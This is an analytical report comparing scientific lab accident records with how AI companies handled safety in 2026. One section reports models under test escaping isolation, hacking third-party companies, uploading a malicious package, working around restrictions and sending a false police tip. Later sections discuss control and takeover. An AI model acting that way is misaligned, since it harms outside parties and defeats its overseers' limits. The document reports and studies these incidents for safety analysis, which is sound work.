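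Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Canada does, so its records give some idea of what the reviews miss. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, counted 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024, of whom 36 had confirmed or suspected infections. Blacksell and colleagues had found only three Canadian infections in published reports covering nearly 22 years. The official system recorded almost 30 times as many per year. Counting suspected cases explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, given its size.

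The same data provide a small test of whether training protects people. Of the 193 people exposed in universities, 13 (6.7%) became infected, compared with 11 of 596 (1.8%) in hospitals. Universities may have had more dangerous exposures, or hospitals may have reported more trivial ones. Infected people had a median of 4.5 years of laboratory experience, compared with 8 years for those who were exposed but not infected, but Tran and colleagues judged this difference too small to matter much in practice. The data cannot show whether experience helps people avoid exposures, because they cover only people who were exposed and the system does not record how many people work in each laboratory.

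There are more reports of near misses. American laboratories sent the government 639 reports of possible releases of especially dangerous germs and toxins between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. It is partly reassuring that most lapses did no harm. But with only 11 infections, the chance that each would spread could still be as high as about 27% by the 3/n rule, so the record is weak evidence about a more contagious germ.

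### When expertise protected people

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, and historians remember Asilomar because it was so unusual for scientists to stop. Thousands of uneventful experiments were never written about, and some accidents are probably still secret. Because the sample is skewed, it can't show how often skilled scientists handle dangers badly, or whether less skilled ones would have done worse. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that skill alone doesn't guarantee that scientists will handle dangers well.

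In most of the accidents, the people involved or their colleagues already knew enough to prevent them, so greater research competence would not have solved the problem. Slotin, for example, did not need a better understanding of plutonium. Castle Bravo is the main exception, because a better physicist might have noticed the reaction in lithium-7, but even there poor planning made the fallout more harmful.

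Expertise protected people most reliably when experts built it into equipment. Remote controls, narrow tanks and weakened bacteria all still work when someone is tired or in a hurry. Biologists had a similar success with the safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* calls its development in 1958 a pivotal advance. These measures still depended on organizations paying for them and making people use them, and several came only after deaths. The ignition calculation and Asilomar are the two cases in which scientists dealt with a danger before it had hurt anyone. In both, the feared disaster was so large that they had a strong personal reason to think about it, and checking or waiting required them to give up fairly little.

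Secrecy made expertise less useful because it kept lessons from the people who needed them. Los Alamos began to circulate accounts of its criticality accidents so that others would not repeat them, and it published its first review in 1967. The Soviet accidents stayed out of that record for decades. When American and Russian specialists compared their accidents in the 1990s, they added 19 Russian ones to the record. They also found that both countries had gone through their worst period at about the same time and had made many of the same mistakes.

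## How AI labs score on the same measures

Like wartime Los Alamos, the leading AI companies have researchers who are extremely good at work nobody has done before, and much of the evidence about the dangers of that work is confidential. Outsiders can still check some of the companies' findings, compare their judgments with what happened, rate their management and look at their accidents. Most of the evidence available to them dates from 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes more than most of its competitors, so it accounts for a large share of this evidence and is easier to criticize.

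### Mathematical findings

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them. The number of failed attempts is roughly public here, whereas in most sciences nobody knows how many attempts failed for each published success.

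The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Readers of those roughly 325 papers mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, while mathematicians have to follow the argument themselves in the other 400 or so. Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn. That is a minimum error rate, because nobody can read hundreds of papers in a day, but even a rate ten times as high would leave an extraordinary body of work.

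OpenAI's research competence is very high, at least in a field where results are unusually easy to check. But outsiders usually can't check a company's claim that its model is safe to release, because they lack the necessary internal records and sometimes the model itself.

### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Anthropic published two reports in 2026 on the risks from its models. Each has a section on automated research, because models that help build their successors could make AI improve faster than anyone can assess it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed both sections.

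In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February report. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and pointed out that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production software, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR then read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too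 low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

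In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing and announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications, but this estimate is uncertain. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including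 other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a very different estimate, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run to finish. But the gap suggests that how productive employees feel is a poor guide to their company's progress.

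None of this shows that Anthropic's public statement in August was false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the true figure could be well below both. The statement's weakness was that it told readers the company placed itself under its own threshold, but not that the company thought it might be over. Anthropic's private judgment was reasonably well calibrated. We know that it differed from the public statement only because Anthropic wrote down a private estimate and let METR read it, so the difference is not evidence that competitors judge themselves any better.

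### Ratings of safety frameworks

For AI companies, the closest equivalent to a management score is a rating of their safety frameworks, the published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, grouped into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process.

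Each company got one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the practice to 100% if the description was exemplary. Commitments worded as "we will" earned more than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. For example, eight companies got 0% on whether they had an executive risk officer. Anthropic got 75% because it has an officer who approves training and release decisions, but it lost marks for not making clear whether that officer makes the decisions or challenges other people's.

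Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have scored higher by adopting commitments that others had already made. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, the criterion closest to what safety researchers mean by safety culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early signs of danger. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory training in information security. Elon Musk's company xAI also got 50%, partly for saying it might survey employees on where AI is heading.

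xAI's score shows how little a framework can reveal about a company's culture. The following year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, examined xAI and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had also released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, despite committing in its framework to share test results. A draft of that framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking limits when it came out in July 2025, and in August xAI published a final version without them.

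The error can also go the other way, since a company with good habits may not write about them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their result on risk culture therefore shows only that most companies promised very little about it in public, not that most have a bad one. The World Management Survey avoided some of these errors by questioning managers who didn't know they were being scored, but it would be hard to keep that from a well-informed AI executive.

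The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, respectively, out of about 4. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

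| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance score (Stelling and colleagues) | Rank among nine (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 7 |

The two ratings put these companies in almost the same order, although the SaferAI team read only the frameworks and the index graders also considered research and test results. This agreement is some evidence that the ratings measure something real, but it may also mean that both give higher scores to companies that publish a lot.

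An overall grade can hide the most important weakness, as it did for the United States in the Global Health Security Index before COVID-19. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute gave six of the nine companies failing grades in that area. The graders stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the test accidents that came to light that summer.

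### The retreat from promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its framework that dropped the company's commitments to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues scored an older version, but they noted that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, whereas other companies had weakened their frameworks without clear explanation.

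By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some of the companies made a pause depend on what competitors did. A serious argument for this condition is that if the most careful company stops alone, it gives up revenue and influence while a less careful one takes the lead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, which fits this argument.

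The argument against the condition is that a promise to pause is most valuable when competition is intense, which is when a conditional promise is least likely to apply. The index's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost". In Carlsmith's terms, the companies have kept working on their ability to measure danger while weakening their promises to hold back.

On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). More than 1,000 people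 signed within a week.

Signatures measure opinion, and such a varied group probably signed for different reasons. The statement is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, because a company can be ahead of its competitors and still fall well short of what the danger requires. The index's graders gave Anthropic only a D+ in the area where the stakes are highest.

Anthropic's published defense of its conduct is stronger on openness than on restraint. When METR complained about heavy redactions in November, the company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

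### Models that left their tests

In the summer and fall of 2026, four leading developers disclosed that models under test had entered or acted on real systems outside the company. To test whether a model can hack, developers give it practice targets in an isolated network. If the isolation fails during the test, the model may try to break into real systems.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models, which had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly.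 Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

In July, OpenAI's agents combined several security flaws to get out of their test environment, then compromised live systems belonging to someone else (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*). The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a report on August 26, and METR did a brief independent investigation of the agents' behavior.

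Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable",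 according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Anthropic took even longer to notice another problem. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, for chemical and biological dangers. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk after the fact, though only to "low".

OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its faulty proofs within a day. Thousands of mathematicians had a reason to read them and could recognize a sign error. A false tip looks like any other to the people who receive it, and at the company it is one action in a very long log. A faulty filter produces no signal unless someone tests or exploits it. The people responsible for these systems may be as able as those who work on mathematics, but they get slower and weaker feedback.

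Anthropic's main correction was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like the remote controls at Los Alamos, the suspension works even when a tester makes a mistake or a model ignores an instruction, and it came only after repeated warnings. However, evaluations without internet access can't show how a model would behave with it.

### Why incident counts cannot rank the labs

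Anthropic has disclosed more of these incidents than Meta, but this does not show that Anthropic is more dangerous. The number the public sees depends on four things:

reported incidents = test runs × incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two labs each run 10,000 tests. The first has ten incidents. Its staff read nearly all the logs, find nine of the incidents and publish all nine. The second has 40 incidents, but its staff find only four and publish two. The public therefore hears of more incidents at the first lab, although the second had four times as many.

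A lab could therefore improve its apparent record by reading fewer logs, and it has a reason to do so if journalists and investors punish companies for each disclosure. Canada's mandatory records of laboratory infections showed how large this kind of undercount can be. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the company for revealing alarming mistakes it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it isn't leaving out the worst ones. That assumption is reasonable, but outsiders can't confirm it from the disclosures alone.

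Dividing incidents by activity would help only if the labs agreed on a unit of activity. Airlines can count flights, which have a definite start and end and carry roughly similar risks. An AI agent's run can last a few seconds or several days, and the agent may have no internet access or may control thousands of accounts. Counting runs would lower the incident rate of a lab that splits its work into many short ones. Counting hours would give an idle agent the same weight as one probing a network, and counting models would give a model with a dozen testers the same weight as one with a hundred million users. Labs would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, since a tip about spam is not equivalent to a break-in.

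Even with a common unit, the figures would soon be out of date because labs replace their best models so often. Outside testers could avoid this problem by running identical tasks on every company's newest model. Such a test would measure the models fairly, but it would not detect configuration mistakes or unread logs inside the labs, which were a large part of what went wrong in 2026.

### Signs of organizational drift

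The incidents could be early mistakes by companies that learn quickly, or signs that the companies are getting used to danger. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found behind the Challenger launch. They trace four mechanisms through Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. In both crashes, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

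| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A late launch schedule left Challenger's engineers having to prove the flight unsafe | Competition between labs, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made O-ring damage seem more acceptable | Passing benchmarks and releasing models without disaster seem to justify the next release |
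| Structural secrecy | Staff at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally and did not report them | Separate safety and product teams keep warnings from reaching those who decide |
| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf | Labs write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them |

In this account, structural secrecy arises because large organizations divide up work, so a warning can get lost between departments even if everyone is honest. The mechanisms operate whether a company follows its safety procedures or bypasses them, so it can complete every required test and still accept a little more danger each time.

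Parts of the 2026 record fit Barkett and colleagues' account. Anthropic, for example, writes its own threshold for accelerated research and decides when it has met it. By the 3/n rule, a few years of releases without a catastrophe also prove little about safety. On other points, their evidence is weak. They assert that people who argue for caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. Three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any lab had a safety framework, so they cannot describe today's release meetings. They have better evidence on structural secrecy, since several safety researchers have left leading labs and publicly complained that products came first.

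A more serious problem is that Barkett and colleagues picked their cases because the organizations failed. Like the accident investigators Perrow criticized, they did not check whether the same conditions are just as common where nothing goes wrong. They accept that their cases show how drift works and not how often it ends badly, and add that complete evidence of drift exists only after the disaster. They also concede that an O-ring is easier to inspect than a model, and that AI companies discuss their own dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

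One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to look at when and why companies revise their safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions would follow new information about safety and make its limits more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, they would follow competitors' moves and make the language more permissive.

Nobody has systematically sorted AI companies' changes to their safeguards into learning and drift, but some recent ones can be sorted roughly. xAI removed capability limits that its own model had exceeded, which looks like drift. Anthropic suspended internet access after incidents, which looks like learning because it tightened a safeguard. The retreat from unilateral pauses is harder to classify. It made policies more permissive, and some companies tied theirs to competitors' behavior, as would be expected from drift. But a company could also have learned that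 pausing alone would achieve little. A fair test would need people to classify many revisions without knowing which company made them or what its competitors had just done.

### Outside assessors and real inspectors

The most promising response to these problems is to give outside evaluators access to the labs. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

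These terms are much better than earlier ones. When METR checked a new Claude model in September, it had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the published summary (METR 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but didn't, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

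METR's assessment of research speed was considerably more thorough. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it used free computing from Anthropic. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can learn what METR concluded and where a redaction mattered, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

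Nuclear inspectors have powers that none of these assessors have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They have a legal right to be there, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because examiners also have a regulator's authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't delay a release.

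In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board also investigates crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator, and it publishes its findings in full. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes anonymously and without blame to a separate national system. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, which would reduce the penalty for looking for problems. The US government has begun work on one part of this. In October its new AI task force assigned an official to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

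Legal powers aren't enough, though. The Federal Aviation Administration had the authority to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the analysis, and its managers overruled their own engineers. Regulators depend on companies partly because the companies have most of the expertise. The same is true of AI, where people learn to evaluate advanced models largely by building them. METR's staff have more of this knowledge than most officials, so the people best able to inspect the labs currently have little authority over them.

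In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception by it. In January, before the new agreements, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. METR's recent work at Anthropic probably goes some way towards the second level, which requires more private information and a look at the whole organization.

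Outside checks may soon depend less on invitations from the labs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills before the US Congress would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, and that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline covers six companies, including all four that disclosed test incidents. But according to Reuters, the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

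## Whether past competence predicts how AI labs will handle dangerous systems

A lab's research record is a guide to its safety only if institutions that do good research also tend to handle their hazards well. A correlation, r, expresses how strong that tendency is. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 research competence is no guide to safe handling at all. If both are in standard deviations above the average institution, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, then

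expected safe handling = r × research competence

**Illustration, with an invented value of r.** Suppose a lab is 2 standard deviations above average in research, which puts it in about the top 2% of institutions. If r is 0.3, its expected safe handling is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Individual institutions vary widely around the expected value, so if scores follow a normal distribution, the lab still has about a 26% chance of being worse than average at safety. Other values of r give very different forecasts for the same lab:

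| r | Expected safe handling | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.6 | 74% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.5% |

A lab that is above average in safety may still not be safe enough. If dangerous AI requires an institution 3 standard deviations above average in safety, and r is 0.3, the lab has about a 0.6% chance of qualifying, compared with 0.13% for an institution picked at random. Its research record makes it more than four times as likely to qualify, but it would still almost certainly fall short.

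To measure r, researchers would have to score many institutions on both their findings and their handling of hazards, and adjust for the difficulty of each. The survey of British university departments covered management and research but not accidents, while Canada's records of laboratory infections don't include ratings of the laboratories' research. The deaths at Los Alamos and the SARS escapes show that r is below 1, but these famous cases are too few to estimate it.

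### How selection and competition could change r

Even a good measurement of r might not apply to AI labs, because they are not a random sample of institutions. Suppose r is 0.5 across all institutions, but the leading labs' scores for research skill vary only 40% as much as those of institutions overall. The correlation among those labs would be about 0.23. Someone comparing only these labs could conclude that skill has nothing to do with safety, even though it helps in general.

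If skipping checks makes research faster, labs can get ahead by skipping them as well as by being very able. A strong research record would then be a weaker sign of safety than it is elsewhere, and possibly a bad sign.

Competition gives labs a reason to skip checks. *Elites and AI* quotes the economist James Miller, who imagines the American and Chinese militaries racing to build superhuman AI. Both would prefer that neither rushed, but each has a reason to rush whatever the other does, either to win or to avoid losing. Miller sees a similar problem with private investors. He compares them to a gambler considering a racehorse with poor odds, when the world will end if the horse loses. The gambler may bet everything on it, because losing the money won't matter if the world ends. Investors in an AI company could likewise ignore the outcomes in which it destroys humanity, since their other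 investments would be worthless then too. This assumes that each investor's money hardly changes the risk.

The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme but did not explain why. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, gave a more specific reason for hope. She argued that Germany would have profited from getting the atomic bomb first, but nobody profits from an AI that escapes control and kills everyone, so rivals have a strong incentive to work together. Her argument depends on how likely the rivals think disaster is, since a government that puts the chance at 1% will focus mainly on what it could gain.

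In a race, even a lab that is excellent at safety research could make the world less safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety increases the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, if a new safeguard halves the danger of any given system but leads a lab to release one that would otherwise be three times as dangerous, the risk rises by half. In the model, the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

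### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

One can also list what a safe project would need and see what is missing, rather than extrapolate from a lab's record. Eliezer Yudkowsky did this in November 2017 in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI, where he works, published in 2022. He rated projects on six dimensions, one of which concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

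| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of alignment | A contract gives control of the technology to the people who understand alignment, not the board | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger |
| Research closure | Staff can keep discoveries unpublished, at some personal cost | A closed group keeps key discoveries secret with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and only people who need information get it |
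| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Staff encrypt files and sign secrecy agreements | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders make vague promises to share the benefits | Leaders openly favor a good long-term future for everyone | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own ideas for improving it |
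| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AI won't automatically obey them | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong | A technical lead who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Able to get a year ahead of the field on a chosen goal | Two years ahead of everyone else |

He described even higher levels for three of the dimensions, such as military-grade security, but thought trying to reach them would probably make things worse.

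The demands for secrecy and a long lead are based on Yudkowsky's expectation that the first project to build AGI would need at least a year before it could safely use the system to stop others from building a dangerous one. In this scenario, anyone who stole the code during that year could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. If a project that screens its staff merges with one that doesn't, the new project has unscreened staff.

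Research competence contributes directly to only one of the six dimensions, resources. In 2017 Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for an adequate score on resources because it had so many outstanding people. He thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had made real progress on alignment mindset, although OpenAI was doing better safety research. These ratings are nine years old, but they show that a lab can be excellent at research and still fail his test.

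Alignment mindset is much harder for an outsider to verify than whether a lab encrypts its files. Yudkowsky believed that people with too little of it can't recognize those with more. He wrote that, in practice, a new project would have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he allowed that one led by the researcher Paul Christiano might have a chance. Because only a few named people can apply this standard, it gives anyone else a weak basis for forecasting how a lab will handle dangerous systems.

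Yudkowsky's demand for secrecy may also be unrealistic. Hatz discusses a history of the atomic bomb by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a lab as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also discusses, warn that secrecy can make an organization deliberate less well and damage the trust that cooperation requires. If Yudkowsky is right that safety requires secrecy and a long lead, and Ord is right that secrecy fails, the outlook is bleak however good the labs are. If AI improves gradually and no single project has to stop the others, secrecy and a long lead matter much less.

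### What high-reliability engineering requires

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked until 2021 as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work on those projects himself, but he saw how his colleagues made things that had to work:

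1. They specify exactly what the device must do, and in what conditions of heat, vibration, load or attack.
2. They build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including the chance that parts fail.
3. They run tests that produce many measurements and compare these with the models. A simple pass would not reveal what the models had left out.
4. They check every stage of construction and, where they can, test the finished device at full scale in realistic conditions.

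Byrnes argues that AI developers can't even begin the first step for AGI, which is to specify what the system should do. A bridge designer knows how far a bridge may sway under a given wind. But suppose someone wants an AGI to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its owners could not have described in advance.

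He nevertheless thinks that developers need the same standard of understanding. His colleagues could test their sensor against heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and it did. Developers can also run safe tests on an AGI, but there will be a first time that many AGIs act on their own and have a chance to take power permanently. He thinks nobody has a chance of succeeding on a first attempt without deep understanding. Nobody understands AI that deeply, and he doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even desire to do this kind of engineering.

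One objection is that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AI that obeys only the letter of a rule will find loopholes, however long the list. If developers could make an AI obey the spirit of a rule, they would need only one rule, "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

One reader of Byrnes's post thought Achiam's view seemed more natural than Byrnes allowed, because AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should behave. Another proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, where it may be useless however reliable it was on the track. He thinks today's models are much better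 at doing a specific thing in a familiar situation than at coping with strange ones.

A third reader proposed having many AIs check one another, the way engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But copies of one model share their training, so they could well fail together, as both O-rings in Challenger's booster joint did in the cold.

Byrnes makes a good case that passing tests is not enough when conditions change. It is less clear that a safe AI needs a specification as complete as a bridge's. People trust human executives without one, though they rely on laws, rivals and a board of directors to limit the damage if that trust is misplaced.

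### Why optimists expect labs to learn in time

Paul Christiano expects the problem of controlling AI to arrive in stages. In a scenario that *Elites and AI* quotes, it becomes clear, perhaps years in advance, that human-level AI is coming, and researchers and governments turn to safety. By the time developers face a hard control problem, they will have faced slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes. They will also have a commercial reason to solve each one, because an uncontrollable AI is not much use. This incentive grows as control gets worse, so the process corrects itself.

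Jonah Sinick gave reasons for optimism about the people in charge. Unchecked AI would threaten them personally, so even those who don't care about the distant future will want to prevent a disaster. He thought powerful people tend to be more rational than others, and he expected information about the danger to spread and people to check risks more thoroughly over time. He was also impressed that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. The nuclear record is weak evidence, since even a fairly reckless world had a good chance of surviving this long. Self-interest is a better argument, but it is much weaker if leaders think the danger is small or see falling behind as a greater threat.

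Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most general argument from experience in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They were responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which argues that developers will get only one try at aligning an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. They argue that cars, planes and electricity became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. They see no reason why AI should be different unless it jumps straight from harmless to unstoppable.

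They expect a long middle period instead, in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances and people will be able to observe the problems and fix them. Microsoft is in a similar position today, since it is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. OpenAI's language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed faults and corrected them, without any great breakthrough in alignment.

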